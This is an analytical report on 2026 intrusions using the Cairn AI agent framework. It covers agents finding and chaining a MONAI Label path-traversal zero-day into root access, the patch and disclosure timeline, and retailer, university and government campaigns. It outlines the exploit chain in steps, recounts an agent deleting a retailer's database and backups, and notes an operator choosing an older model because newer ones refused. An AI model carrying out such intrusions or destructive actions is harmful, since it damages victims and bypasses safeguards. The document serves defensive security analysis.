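MONAI Label belongs to Project MONAI (Medical Open Network for AI), an open-source collaboration that Nvidia and King's College London started. The project is better known for the MONAI framework, a code library for building and training medical imaging models. MONAI Label, by contrast, is a finished program that accepts requests from other computers. The flaw is in the part of MONAI Label that stores uploaded images and labels, so teams that use only the framework don't have it.

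### Why a stranger could reach the server

MONAI Label's login system is off by default. Unless someone turns it on, any computer that can reach the server over the network can send it requests, according to The Hacker News.

This default is convenient for a researcher trying the program on a laptop, where nobody else can connect to it, and it may be tolerable on a closed hospital network. It becomes dangerous when someone moves the same setup to a machine open to the internet, because the program works just as well there and the owner gets no reminder that the login is still off.

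The agents could reach the server's web interface directly from the internet, according to KBY Technologies. Amazon's published findings don't explain why the server was open. A laboratory might open one so that doctors at another hospital can label scans, or so that students can work from home. A server can also be exposed by accident, because many universities obtained large blocks of IP addresses in the early days of the internet and some still give ordinary lab machines public addresses.

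Reed asks whether tools that laboratories install themselves are missing from the central IT department's inventory, and who last checked whether outsiders could reach them. Reed has no evidence about this university, but the explanation is plausible. An IT department can't protect a program it doesn't know about, and a doctoral student can set up a labeling server for one project and graduate while it is still running.

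### How the flaw works

A request to upload a scan includes an identifier for the file. MONAI Label added this identifier to its storage folder's path and saved the file at the resulting path, without checking that this was inside the folder. File paths can include steps that lead back out of a folder, so a caller could choose an identifier that made the server save the file elsewhere.

Suppose a museum collects old family photographs. Visitors hand a clerk a photograph and a slip saying where to file it in the photo cabinet, such as "Weddings, 1962". One visitor instead hands over a typed page, with a slip that says "leave the photo cabinet, go to the staff room and put this in the folder of instructions for new employees". The clerk always follows the slips exactly, so the page goes into the folder.

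The museum could prevent this by telling the clerk to check that each item is going into the photo cabinet. MONAI Label had no equivalent check. Reed calls this a basic input-validation failure, meaning the program trusted outside text without examining it. Path traversal is one of the oldest and best-understood flaws in web software, and the usual fix is a few lines of code.

The flaw lets a caller write files only where the account running MONAI Label has permission to write. On a server where that account has few permissions, the damage might be limited to the stored scans and labels, though an attacker could still overwrite months of researchers' work.

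### Eleven minutes to writing files

The agents first identified the software on the server, according to a SecurityWeek report that IANS quotes, and then mapped its interface. The mapping may have been easy, because many programs of this kind publish a list of the requests they accept so that programmers can connect their own tools. MONAI Label's source code is also public, although the published accounts don't indicate whether the agents read it.

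While mapping the interface, the agents found an upload function with a filename field. They tested the field for path traversal, and it was vulnerable. About 11 minutes after they started mapping, they could write files of their choice to the server.

A penetration tester who saw a file name in an upload request would probably test it for path traversal early on, so the agents didn't need an unusual idea. But they had to recognize the field as promising, design a suitable test and interpret the server's response, and nobody had told them that this program had a weakness. At the average pace of the failed Redis operation, they would have completed fewer than two actions in 11 minutes, so they either worked faster here or needed very few steps.

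The figure leaves out the time the agents took to find the server on the operator's list and identify the software. It also isn't clear when in the 48 hours the 11 minutes fell. Constantin calls the MONAI Label server the third target, but this may only be the order in which Amazon described the attacks.

The 11 minutes measure how quickly the agents found the flaw once they were looking in the right place. MONAI Label 0.8.5, which has the flaw, came out in 2024, so the flaw had been in public code for well over a year and a half before the agents looked at it. KBY Technologies argues that the 11 minutes matter more than the 48 hours, and sees the case as a sign that the time between a flaw appearing and someone finding it is shrinking, but the 11 minutes don't measure that time.

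It is also a single success, so it doesn't show how long agents usually take to find such a flaw.

Amazon's CJ Moses, whom Greig quotes, warned that an agent that finds and exploits a zero-day within minutes finishes before many security teams can review an alert by hand. This is a reasonable worry, but after 11 minutes the agents in this case still needed another session to gain root access. That gave the university more time to respond, if anyone had noticed. The amount of extra time is not public, but it was probably less than two days, given the length of the campaign.

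### From writing files to root access

After finding the flaw, the agents were like the museum visitor whose page is in the staff room. The page has no effect until an employee reads it and follows its instructions.

In the later session, the agents used the flaw to plant a file where Python, the language MONAI Label is written in, looks for code to run whenever it starts. The program was already running, so the file had no immediate effect. The agents then used MONAI Label's training feature to start a new Python process. According to The Hacker News, that process ran the planted file, which opened a connection from the server to the attacker. The connection gave the agents shell access with root rights.

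The agents needed the flaw only to plant the file. To get it run, they asked the labeling server to train a model, which is an ordinary request. The server started a new process for the training, and that process read the file and followed the agents' instructions.

This part of the attack arguably took more understanding than finding the flaw. The agents had to know where Python looks for code, realize that the running program wouldn't load the file, and find a feature that would start a new process. All of this information is in public documentation and source code, but the agents had to combine it for a program that few attackers had studied.

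This kind of connection is called a reverse shell because the victim's computer connects to the attacker's instead of the other way around. Attackers like this method because firewalls often restrict incoming connections more than outgoing ones, which servers need to download updates, for example.

The agents got root access because of how the university ran the server. MONAI Label was almost certainly running as root already, since a new process normally has the same rights as the program that started it, and no published account mentions a separate step in which the agents raised their own rights. Researchers sometimes run software as root to avoid permission errors, and software in a container often runs as root unless someone changes the setting.

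If this server ran MONAI Label in a container, the agents might have had root access only inside that container. It isn't clear from the accounts of Amazon's findings whether this was the case. The result was specific to one server, and The Hacker News notes that another MONAI Label system might not give an attacker the same access.

Several conditions had to hold for this route to work:

| Condition | What would probably have happened otherwise |
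|---|---|
| The agents could reach MONAI Label over the network | They could not have sent it any requests |
| The login was off | They would have needed a working username and password |
| MONAI Label could write where Python looks for code | They could have changed data but not run code this way |
| Callers could start a training run | The planted file would have had no effect until something else started Python |
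| The server could connect to outside computers | The code would have run without giving them a shell |
| MONAI Label ran as root | They would have had ordinary shell access |

The university could have changed any of these without knowing about the flaw. Turning on the login might have been enough, since the agents found no working login anywhere else in the campaign. Running MONAI Label under an ordinary account would have kept them from getting root access directly, but they would still have had a shell and could have looked for another flaw to gain more privileges.

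### The tunnel into a second university

In another session, the operator took a more active part and gave the agents a tunnel into the network of a second university, which also ran MONAI Label. Connections through a tunnel appear to come from the computer that relays them, so machines on the network may restrict them less than connections from the internet.

The operator then directed the agents to attack other machines on that network, according to Bot Mutiny. The published accounts don't mention whether the agents broke into any.

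Amazon saw the tunnel in the Cairn history but only inferred that the attacker had set it up by exploiting the MONAI Label flaw on a server there. The Hacker News and KBY Technologies keep this distinction, but Greig reports the second breach as fact and refers to "several universities" in the opening.

The inference is reasonable because the second university ran the same vulnerable program and the tunnel appeared after the agents had discovered the flaw. By then the attacker had a working exploit and a reason to look for other servers where it might succeed.

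But the operator could also have got in with a stolen password, through another flaw, or by buying access from another criminal. MONAI Label was on the network, but its login may have been turned on, and outsiders may not have been able to reach it. Amazon had to infer that the attacker used the flaw there, so the exposed panel apparently held no record of that attack. If it happened, the operator may have carried it out by hand, with another program, or on another Cairn server.

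It is clearer that someone had unauthorized access to the second network than how they got it. A working tunnel needs a foothold, such as a hijacked machine or a stolen remote-access account. The second university could probably find out how they got in by checking its MONAI Label server for files outside the storage folder and its logs for an unexpected training run. Neither university has published such an investigation.

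### Testing the zero-day claim

Amazon called the flaw a zero-day with high confidence because it found no fix, bug report, advisory or database entry for it. The newest version of MONAI Label in September, 0.8.5, was vulnerable, which confirms the lack of a fix. Installing every update would therefore not have removed the flaw.

It is harder to establish whether the maintainers already knew about the flaw. Researchers often report flaws privately so that attackers don't learn about them before a fix is ready. If someone had sent the maintainers a private report in August, Amazon's search would have missed it, and the flaw would not strictly have been a zero-day. However, an earlier private report is unlikely, because maintainers usually credit the person who first reports a flaw, and these maintainers credited AWS.

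The search could also have missed a public description in an unexpected place, such as a student's thesis, conference slides or a post on a small Chinese-language forum. Or a user might have reported the symptom without recognizing the danger, for example by complaining that a scan with an odd name had ended up in the wrong folder. An analyst who searched bug reports for security terms could easily overlook that complaint.

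Similar flaws in the wider MONAI framework were already public. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58755* (2025), an entry in the software company's vulnerability database, dates from September 9, 2025, almost exactly a year before the attacks. The framework unpacked zip files without checking where their contents would go, so a malicious zip file could overwrite system files. The framework could also download zip files from a link, which gave attackers more ways to deliver a malicious one. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21851* (2026), from January, describes the same kind of mistake in a single download function. The framework already had a safe way to unpack files and used it in similar functions, so the programmers apparently forgot to use it in this one.

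These entries don't contradict Amazon's report, because they concern how a different program unpacks zip files, not how MONAI Label stores uploads. Updating the framework would not have fixed MONAI Label. But the entries showed that the project's programmers had trusted outside file names at least twice, which gave anyone who read them a reason to check MONAI Label for the same mistake. The entries might have been in the training data of the agents' language model, or an agent might have found them online, but there is no published evidence of either.

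The evidence that the agents found the flaw without being told about it is the Cairn history, in which the operator asked only for shell access and the agents came to the upload function by mapping the interface. A search of vulnerability databases cannot show this, nor can it rule out that another attacker had secretly discovered the flaw earlier. In that case, the flaw would still have been a zero-day, but the agents would not have been the first to find it.

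## September to November 2026: reporting, fixing and listing the flaw

Amazon found the operator's Cairn panel on September 10, but people who ran MONAI Label could not install a fixed version until November 22. Most of the dates in between come from public pages on GitHub, where the maintainers keep the source code, and from the CVE and KEV databases.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Amazon's find |
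|---|---|---|
| September 10 | Amazon finds the exposed panel | 0 |
| October 19 | The maintainers add a fix to the source code | 39 |
| November 18 | The maintainers publish their advisory | 69 |
| November 20 | Amazon publishes its report, and the CVE record appears | 71 |
| November 22 | The maintainers release version 0.8.6, which contains the fix | 73 |
| November 23 | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog | 74 |
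| November 25 | The maintainers release version 0.8.8 | 76 |
| November 26 | Deadline for US federal agencies | 77 |

Amazon's CJ Moses said that the company had contacted the maintainers about the flaw, according to Greig, but the published accounts don't give the date. It was presumably before October 19, since the advisory credits AWS and the fix was probably a response to its report.

Without knowing when Amazon wrote to the maintainers, it is impossible to tell how much of the first 39 days each side took. Amazon's analysts had to read the agents' history, work out which program they had attacked and search for earlier reports of the flaw. The maintainers then had to confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They took about a month if Amazon wrote to them in mid-September, but only a few days if it wrote in mid-October.

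### Eleven minutes and 73 days

The source code had no fix for 39 days, about 5,100 times as long as the agents' 11 minutes, and users could not install the fix for 73 days, about 9,600 times as long.

These ratios exaggerate the attackers' advantage somewhat. The 11 minutes cover one stage of an attack on one server, while the 73 days cover everything from Amazon's discovery to a finished product. The agents also needed to succeed only once, whereas the maintainers had to stop the attack without breaking the software for laboratories that use it every day.

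Still, 73 days is a long time for a flaw that attackers are already using. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, but only 7 if attackers are exploiting it. MONAI Label's maintainers took far longer than 7 days, although an open-source research project has fewer people to work on a fix than a large software company.

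The fix was probably a small code change, so most of the 73 days must have been spent on other work, such as reporting the flaw, reviewing the fix and preparing a release. A faster programmer, human or AI, would have shortened the wait only a little.

### What the fix changes

The fix makes MONAI Label check where an upload would end up and refuse it unless that location is inside an approved folder, according to The Hacker News.

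MONAI Label also rejects empty names and names that begin with a dot. Two dots in a file path mean "go up one folder", which is how a caller could originally leave the storage folder. On Linux, a dot at the start of a name marks a hidden file, where programs often keep their settings.

The fix covers both image and label uploads, which had the same weakness. Jack (2026), in *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968*, adds that version 0.8.6 fixes a second path traversal, in a feature that unpacks uploaded archives (files that contain other files). MONAI Label had not checked the names of the files inside. The wider MONAI framework had almost the same flaw in its handling of zip files a year earlier. The release notes give the second flaw no CVE number of its own, so a laboratory that searched only for the first flaw's number could miss it.

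Three days after 0.8.6, the maintainers released 0.8.8, which fixes two more critical flaws in the same server. Jack therefore recommends upgrading straight to 0.8.8. Researchers often find more flaws in a program once one has drawn attention to it, and a program with few previous security reports may have had few people looking for flaws.

### A fix that users could not install

MONAI Label's maintainers merged the fix into the main source code on October 19, after a colleague had reviewed it. Most users instead install a release, a numbered version that the maintainers package for download, so they wouldn't get the fix until a new release included it.

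The new release of MONAI Label took another 34 days. On November 21, The Hacker News found that the newest package was still 0.8.5 and that the advisory promised a fix in a future release. Users with the right skills could have built the program from the corrected source code, but they would have needed to know of a reason to do so, and the advisory did not appear until November 18.

The maintainers' reasons for the delay are not public. The project had not released a version since 2024, so they may have had other changes to finish and test first. Version 0.8.6 needs Python 3.11 or later (Trent, 2026, *Security Check-in Quick Hits*), which can be an obstacle for a laboratory with an older server. Upgrading Python may break other programs that depend on the old version. Python's standard installer also skips releases that don't support the machine's Python version, so someone who runs the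 usual update command on an old server may still have 0.8.5 and think the update worked.

Some news coverage got the date of the patch wrong. Ferris (2026) wrote in *Cairn AI agents found a MONAI Label zero-day on their own* that the maintainers had patched the flaw on November 18, which is when they published the advisory. Greig wrote on November 20 that they had fixed the bug. They had fixed it in the source code, but most users could not yet install the fix, so a reader who updated MONAI Label that day would have got the vulnerable version.

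### Publishing before the release

From October 19, anyone could read the corrected source code. Attackers sometimes study fixes to open-source programs to find the flaws in older versions. A new check on file names, for example, strongly suggests that the old version lacked one. A language model can do this analysis quickly and for little money. For the next month, an attacker who watched the project could have learned about the flaw before the exposed laboratories did.

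The GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA-qc22-rmgc-vg94) made this much easier because it describes which upload functions are vulnerable and why. Two days later, Amazon explained how the agents had gone from writing files to root access. Amazon didn't name the program, but an attacker could connect the two documents as easily as Reed did. Between November 20 and 22, users had no new version to install, even though attackers had a good description of both halves of the attack.

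One argument for publishing anyway was that the operator in the university attacks had known about the flaw since September, so keeping it secret protected laboratories only from other attackers. Another was that users who knew about the flaw could protect themselves without a new version. The Hacker News advised them to block outside access with firewall rules and turn on the login, and warned against relying on a hard-to-guess web address.

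But none of this required publishing before the release. The maintainers had already waited a month after merging the fix, and as it turned out, waiting four more days would have let them announce the flaw and the release together. Amazon would have had to wait only two more days. Neither has explained why it published first. Amazon may have agreed on a date with the maintainers, and the release then ran late.

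### What the maintainers advise

The maintainers' advice, as Reed summarizes it, is to do four things:

- update to version 0.8.6
- turn on the login
- keep the server off untrusted networks
- run it under an account without administrative rights

The last three would each have interfered with the attack on the university, and they also help against flaws that nobody has found yet. Jack notes that the project's README already included a warning that the server is not meant to be exposed to the internet. The university's server was exposed anyway, which suggests that a warning in the documentation is weak protection when the program starts without a login.

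Turning on the login only partly protects a version that hasn't been updated. According to Jack, someone with an ordinary annotator account can still exploit the flaw. A university might give such accounts to dozens of students and visiting doctors, and an attacker would need only one of their passwords.

Updating also doesn't remove an attacker who has already got in. The advisory lists several ways to go from writing a file to running code, including changing MONAI Label's own program files, adding a key that lets the attacker log in and scheduling a command. A new version would probably overwrite altered program files, but it would leave the key and the scheduled command in place. An administrator who looks only for the kind of file that Cairn's agents planted could miss a break-in that used another of these methods.

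### The CVE record

Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026), a copy of the CVE record with added commentary, lists MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE program, as the source. The maintainers' page still showed no CVE number the next day, which The Hacker News attributed to a delay in updating it.

The record dates the first attacks to September, but that date may not be independent support for Amazon's account, or for the conclusion that the unnamed program was MONAI Label. One of the record's four references is a news story in The Register about Amazon's report. Whoever wrote the record may have taken the date from that story and connected it to MONAI Label through the advisory, as others did.

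### CISA's two answers

CISA cited evidence of active exploitation when it added the flaw to the KEV catalog, as reported in The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026). But Reed noticed that CISA's assessment on the CVE record listed the exploitation status as "none".

CISA attaches short assessments of this kind to many CVE records to help organizations decide what to fix first. The exploitation field can be "none", a public example of an attack, or active exploitation. "None" means that the analysts had no evidence of attacks or public attack code when they made the assessment, not that they had ruled out attacks.

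The assessment was most likely out of date. CISA dates each assessment, and a later change to the record doesn't necessarily update it. GCVE's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), an entry for an unrelated flaw in an Amazon programming tool, has an assessment of "none" dated June 2, although the record changed as late as October 20. For MONAI Label, an analyst could have filled in the assessment on Friday, November 20, and a colleague could have added the flaw to the catalog after the weekend.

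This doesn't fully explain the "none", because the record's description mentioned exploitation from the start. The analyst may have overlooked the description or wanted better evidence than one sentence. Either way, the KEV listing is the better guide to CISA's view, since CISA bases it on evidence of attacks.

The listing adds little to the evidence about the university attacks. As Reed observed, CISA linked only to the maintainers' advisory and fix. It did not say whose attacks it had based the listing on, and it may have relied on Amazon's report.

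Besides installing an update, CISA requires agencies to check for a break-in and to stop using the program if they have no way to protect it, according to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026). CISA lists the flaw's use in ransomware attacks as unknown, meaning that it has no confirmed case.

The three-day deadline fell on Thanksgiving. CISA (2026) presented the June directive behind it as a way to fix dangerous flaws faster while putting off less urgent ones. The directive allows some flexibility. The legal blog Inside Privacy explains that taking a server off the internet can change its deadline, because public exposure is one of the four criteria. An agency whose server needed a newer version of Python could disconnect it first and upgrade afterwards. However, an agency could meet the deadline by installing version 0.8.6 and still have the two critical holes that the maintainers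 closed in 0.8.8 the day before.

### Notifying the universities

AWS notified the universities through a government partner, Greig reported. They needed to know sooner than MONAI Label's other users because an attacker had controlled a server at one or more of them, and waiting for an update would have given the attacker more time to use it.

Warning victims through a government makes sense when they are not Amazon customers. An email from a foreign company saying that a server has been hacked looks a lot like a scam, and Amazon may not have known whom to contact. Many countries have a national computer emergency response team that keeps a list of security contacts and can vouch for the warning.

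AWS has not named the partner. The date of the warning is also unknown, so the attacker could have kept control of the server for a few hours or for several weeks. It is unclear whether the partner warned every university on the operator's list or only those where the agents had made progress, and whether any of the universities had already noticed the attacks.

Amazon could have given the date of the warning without identifying anyone. There are good reasons to keep the universities' names private. Naming a university that still ran an unpatched server in November would have made it an obvious target, and victims may be less willing to cooperate if they expect publicity.

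Universities that received no warning can search their old connection logs for the two IP addresses Amazon published with its report. A match would be a good reason to investigate, but finding none would prove little, because attackers can easily change addresses and many servers delete their logs after a few weeks.

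## July to October 2026: other attackers found using Cairn

Almost two months before Amazon's report, the Israeli firm Gambit Security described an operator using Cairn to steal card data from online retailers. Two other security companies, NorForge and VULONE, published accounts of more Cairn attacks around October 19.

### The attacks on online retailers

Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, pieced the campaign together from the operator's staging server, a machine where an attacker keeps tools and stolen data. The operator had been active since July and combined three open-source AI tools:

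- Strix searched websites for weaknesses
- Cairn tried to break in, sometimes starting from what Strix had found
- Hermes, an agent with a long-term memory, launched and steered the attacks and carried out some of the hacking itself

Between September 10 and 15, the operator launched 105 Cairn projects, and the attacks compromised at least 27 companies "to varying degrees". (Reuters later reported 25.) The thieves took the details of at least 600,000 unexpired cards from two companies. They also planted skimmers, scripts that copy card details as customers type them, on five companies' websites.

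In one completed Cairn project, the agents exploited a flaw in a shop's login form to read the one-time codes that protected the administrators' accounts. They then gained root access to the shop's server, where they found a password that let them also take over the company's blog server.

The agents could also do damage that brought the operator no obvious benefit. Reed reported that an agent cleaning up after an attack on a bicycle retailer deleted 180 database tables, including the backup tables that the retailer kept in the same database. This was probably a mistake, since someone who wants to keep stealing cards from a shop has little reason to break it.

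The operator typed 1,951 prompts to Hermes over 260 sessions, an average of about 7.5 per session. Most were short instructions in Chinese about what to try next. Hermes used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 because newer models had refused its requests, while the Cairn agents used DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, a Chinese model.

Sela had three kinds of evidence: stolen data on the server, skimmers on victims' websites, and the agents' own logs and claims. Sela relied on the logs and claims alone where there was nothing else, because the other evidence had confirmed substantial parts of them. This is reasonable, but the claims that Sela couldn't check may be less accurate than the rest, because a real break-in is more likely than an imagined one to leave other evidence.

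The "$25 a company" in the title is the average cost of a completed scan in the operator's own accounts, where individual scans ranged from $3.13 to $79.31. Not every scan led to a break-in, so the cost per company breached must have been higher. Sela estimates the operator spent $12,000 to $18,000 on language models over about seven weeks.

### NorForge's search for open panels

Gambit's findings prompted Snorre Fagerland, principal threat researcher at NorForge, to look for other attackers' servers. Shodan and Censys are search engines that index internet-connected computers, much as Google indexes web pages. A Cairn panel is a website with a recognizable appearance, so searching these engines for its features produces a list of addresses. Most of the AI hacking tools that Fagerland found this way required a login, but many Cairn panels did not.

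The search began around October 2. Some panels were empty, and others seemed to be demonstrations or the work of legitimate penetration testers. After setting these aside, Snorre judged more than 20 likely malicious and grouped many into clusters by their targets, language and instructions. All the malicious panels seemed to belong to people who wanted money. One operator stole a large collection of card data and another tried to get the agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Claims Journal.

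The largest cluster, which NorForge calls AIA0001, had 14 panels and more than 1,100 projects. Its operator wrote in Chinese and mostly attacked organizations in the United States, Japan and Australia. The operator seemed to want lasting access to online shops and payment systems, which they could turn into money later.

Software appears to have chosen many of the targets. In a typical task, the agents were told that the listed sites were real shops with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and that Playwright, a program that controls a web browser, had checked that each one accepted orders. A person with such a system can start hundreds of projects without looking at any of the websites.

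Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives NorForge's estimates that about 10% of the projects succeeded and that the average project cost around $5, or about $50 per success. NorForge could not see how much the agents had used the language models, so its cost estimate is much less certain than Gambit's figures, which include a record of what the operator spent. The clusters also had different standards for calling a project complete.

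It is also uncertain which model was used. Some agents' labels combined the names Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Dentro Cairn* (Fadda, 2026) reports Snorre's warning that such labels are only clues. If the labels are accurate, the operator was running DeepSeek's model inside Anthropic's coding program, so the name "Claude Code" does not show that an Anthropic model was used.

### Where "over 100 organizations" comes from

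The best-known figures come from *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026), published on October 20, which attributed the attacks to at least three actors. The count in its headline had appeared a day earlier in Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), where it refers to a single Chinese-speaking hacker rather than to all three actors together. That hacker was the most prolific operator Snorre observed, and so almost certainly the one behind AIA0001.

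That hacker's agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites since September 25. A success rate of about 10% would give roughly 120 breaches, so the figures are consistent, but they are not independent because both come from the same panels. The "three actors" are probably the three clusters in Fadda's summary of NorForge's study. A short description accompanying Arghire's article refers to "hundreds of organizations", which fits the number attacked better than the number breached.

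NorForge had not named the victims, so Reuters reporters identified them from the Cairn records and contacted them. Claims Journal reported that the farm equipment maker Deere had dealt with an incident and saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja confirmed a break-in at a separate website that held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by a supplier, and two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins.

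These replies make it much more likely that the panels recorded real attacks. They also show that "breached" can describe very limited access. An intruder on SharkNinja's support site was still far from having access to its payment systems or factories. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken from any of the victims.

### VULONE's 66 operations

The targets in VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* were more sensitive. They included Vietnam's defense and public security ministries, Taiwan's legislature and Indonesia's state intelligence agency. The targets also included many companies, some outside Asia, such as the car rental company Hertz.

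The tool was Cairn or something built on it. VULONE identified it as such. The server held maintenance scripts with Cairn in their names, and records of a dispatcher and worker containers, which match Cairn's design.

After a tip from a security researcher on X, VULONE downloaded files from a folder that the operator had left open to the internet from September 29 to October 15. It then accessed the server itself, "under authorization", and copied 16.4 gigabytes of data. The word "hacked" in the title can refer only to this server access, since anyone could download the open folder. Machines at more than 19,000 IP addresses sent requests to the folder, and someone else was downloading the same databases while VULONE was collecting them.

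The second step matters for judging the evidence because a panel shows mainly what the agents reported, while the server also held the operator's command history and the dispatcher's logs. An investigator could check a claimed break-in against those records. Entering an attacker's server without permission can be illegal, so it also matters who authorized it. Presumably it was someone other than the operator, such as the hosting company or a police force.

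VULONE counted 66 projects between September 24 and October 14, and 48 of them gained some access. The agents had full administrative rights in 6 of the 48, could run commands with lesser rights in 39, and got only as far as a web shell in 3. A web shell is a small program planted on a website that accepts an attacker's commands. VULONE also refers to "48 systems", but 48 is the number of projects that got into at least one system.

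That is a success rate of 73%, about seven times NorForge's estimate for other operators. This operator may have been more skilled or picked easier targets. The rate may also be high because it covers only the 66 projects still on the server. VULONE counted 116 worker containers, and Cairn normally gives each project its own, so the operator may have deleted dozens of projects, perhaps the failures. But Cairn might also have replaced some containers during a project, so the extra 50 are weak evidence of missing projects.

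The operator paid for the models partly through six subscriptions and rotated among 16 accounts on CodeBuddy, a coding assistant. VULONE saw this as a way to avoid costs. Cost estimates based on the list price of a model's output could therefore be far too high for an attacker who uses flat-rate or free accounts.

### Why the figures cannot be added up

The sources counted different things, so adding Gambit's 27 companies, Reuters' 100 and VULONE's 48 systems would give a poor estimate of how many organizations Cairn had broken into by October.

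Suppose a shoe company has a shop and a blog on separate servers. An operator's first Cairn project against the shop fails. A second gets into the shop's server and from there into the blog's. That makes two projects, one target, two systems reached and one organization breached. If the company also owns a sandal brand with its own shop, and the operator attacks that too, an investigator has to decide whether to count the brand as a second organization.

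| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sela | 105 | Cairn projects launched in six days |
| Sela | At least 27 | Companies compromised to any degree, with any of three tools |
| Snorre | Over 1,100 | Projects on the 14 panels of one cluster |
| Claims Journal | Over 1,200 | Websites that one hacker's agents tried to break into |
| Claims Journal | Over 100 | Companies whose websites that hacker's agents broke into |
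| VULONE | 66 | Projects found on one operator's server |
| VULONE | 48 | Projects among those 66 that gained some access |

Even within one campaign, dividing Gambit's 27 companies by its 105 projects gives an unreliable success rate for Cairn (26%). The operator was also attacking with Hermes, several projects may have had the same target, and someone had deleted 57 of the projects before Gambit could analyze them.

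The same problem affects counts of stolen cards. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) summarizes a later case documented by the security company SOCRadar, which has medium confidence that Cairn agents extracted the cards. The total is higher than Gambit's but includes expired cards, which Gambit did not count. In SOCRadar's case, 400,250 of the cards were unexpired.

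The campaigns may also overlap. VULONE concluded that its operator was not the one in Gambit's report, but AIA0001 could be Gambit's operator on new servers. Both worked in Chinese, attacked online shops and seem to have used the same DeepSeek model. AIA0001's attacks on shops began three days after Gambit's report, in which Sela mentioned efforts to take the old servers offline. This is far from proof, since many criminals attack shops and cheap models are popular. If they are the same operator, Gambit and Reuters may have counted some of the same companies.

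### What open servers leave out

Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document attacks with Cairn, by Zorz's count. NorForge, VULONE, Amazon and SOCRadar all learned about the attacks because an operator had left a server open, and Gambit also worked from a server it had recovered. The reports show that some people attack with Cairn, but not how many, because this way of finding attacks misses operators who protect their servers with a password.

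Records that attackers accidentally leave exposed are excellent evidence about particular attacks. But they come only from attackers who keep records and are careless with them, so even a large number of these records wouldn't show how many attackers there were.

The sample also overrepresents large operators. Suppose each panel independently has a 10% chance of being open when a researcher looks. An operator with one panel has a 10% chance of discovery, while an operator with 14 has a 77% chance (1 − 0.9^14) that at least one is open. In practice, one operator's panels are not independent, because someone who forgets to set a password on one server will probably forget on the others. This makes the bias smaller, but an operator with many panels still has more chances to make a mistake.

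Other biases are harder to predict. Careless operators may be less skilled, so their success rates could be lower than those of operators who stay hidden. They may also prefer easy targets, which would raise their success rates.

The evidence may also get worse as attackers learn from these reports. Anyone who read NorForge's study in October knew that researchers were searching for open panels, and a firewall rule is enough to hide one. A fall in the number of open panels could mean that fewer people are attacking with Cairn, or only that more of them are hiding their panels.

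### Were states using Cairn too?

NorForge saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the panels. Snorre added that it might still exist, since one would expect state hackers to know how to secure a dashboard. If that assumption is right, the open panels can't show whether state hackers use Cairn, because any who did would have secured their panels.

The November reports cast some doubt on the assumption. The operator Amazon described, whom it linked to China with moderate confidence, attacked universities and left a panel open. Unit 42 reported Cairn attacks on semiconductor, defense and civil-society organizations, which are more typical targets for spies than for card thieves. Google also saw attackers using Cairn. Reed treats this as independent evidence that attackers use the tool, but not as support for Amazon's attribution.

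But neither an operator's location nor the choice of targets proves that a state was involved. The operator VULONE described attacked ministries and an intelligence agency, yet VULONE judged the motive to be financial and found no evidence of state sponsorship. A criminal can sell access to a ministry's systems, perhaps to a government. States also hire private contractors, who may be as likely as anyone else to leave a dashboard unsecured. The November reports therefore make it more plausible that people working for a state have used Cairn, but they don't establish it.

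## November 12, 2026: Unit 42 on breaches at 10 of 19 targeted organizations

Unit 42 is the threat-intelligence team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks. In August 2026, it warned that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers and that organizations were unprepared for what would come next (Kapko, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, 2026). On November 12, Unit 42 reported that Chinese-speaking attackers had used Cairn to run 25 operations against at least 19 organizations in August and September, and had gained access to or taken data from 10 of them. Zorz (2026) adds in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that the attackers often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal.

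The campaign began only a few weeks after the first known attacks with Cairn, on online retailers, but most of its targets had little to offer a thief looking for card numbers:

- seven were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing
- three worked in defense or defense policy
- four were human rights or civil-society groups
- at least five fell outside these groups

### What the figures count

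An organization counts among the 10 if the attackers gained unauthorized access or retrieved data. This broad definition covers a company where the attackers made themselves administrators, and presumably a program whose website gave out user records to outsiders.

Unit 42 could not link every operation to a target, so the totals don't show how many operations succeeded, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026). The attackers also tried some targets more than once, so 10 out of 25 is not Cairn's success rate.

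Even the share of organizations breached, 10 of 19 or 53%, is uncertain. If three of the operations that Unit 42 couldn't place were attacks on three more organizations, the share would range from 45% (10 of 22) if all three failed to 59% (13 of 22) if all three succeeded. NorForge's estimate of about 10% isn't comparable because it is based on projects, not organizations.

The operations lasted from about 20 minutes to more than 50 hours, and the longest took more time than the whole known campaign against the universities. An operation's length is little guide to how it went, because a 20-minute operation may have been a quick break-in or the agents may have found nothing to attack.

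Unit 42 also reported simultaneous attempts against 19 organizations within two weeks (336 hours). If all 25 operations took place in that period and each lasted 50 hours, they would total 1,250 hours, an average of fewer than four running at once. Many were much shorter. "Simultaneous" therefore probably means that several attacks overlapped at any given time, unless the operator started nearly all of them together and then did little for the rest of the two weeks. One person could not carry out even two or three attacks by hand, day and night, for two weeks.

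### A customized Cairn

The attackers ran their own modified copy of Cairn on a server in Hong Kong. It included a skill pack for exploiting flaws, called "AIScan Runner Skills", that the public version lacks. A skill pack is a bundle of instructions, often with small programs, that an agent can use for a particular kind of task.

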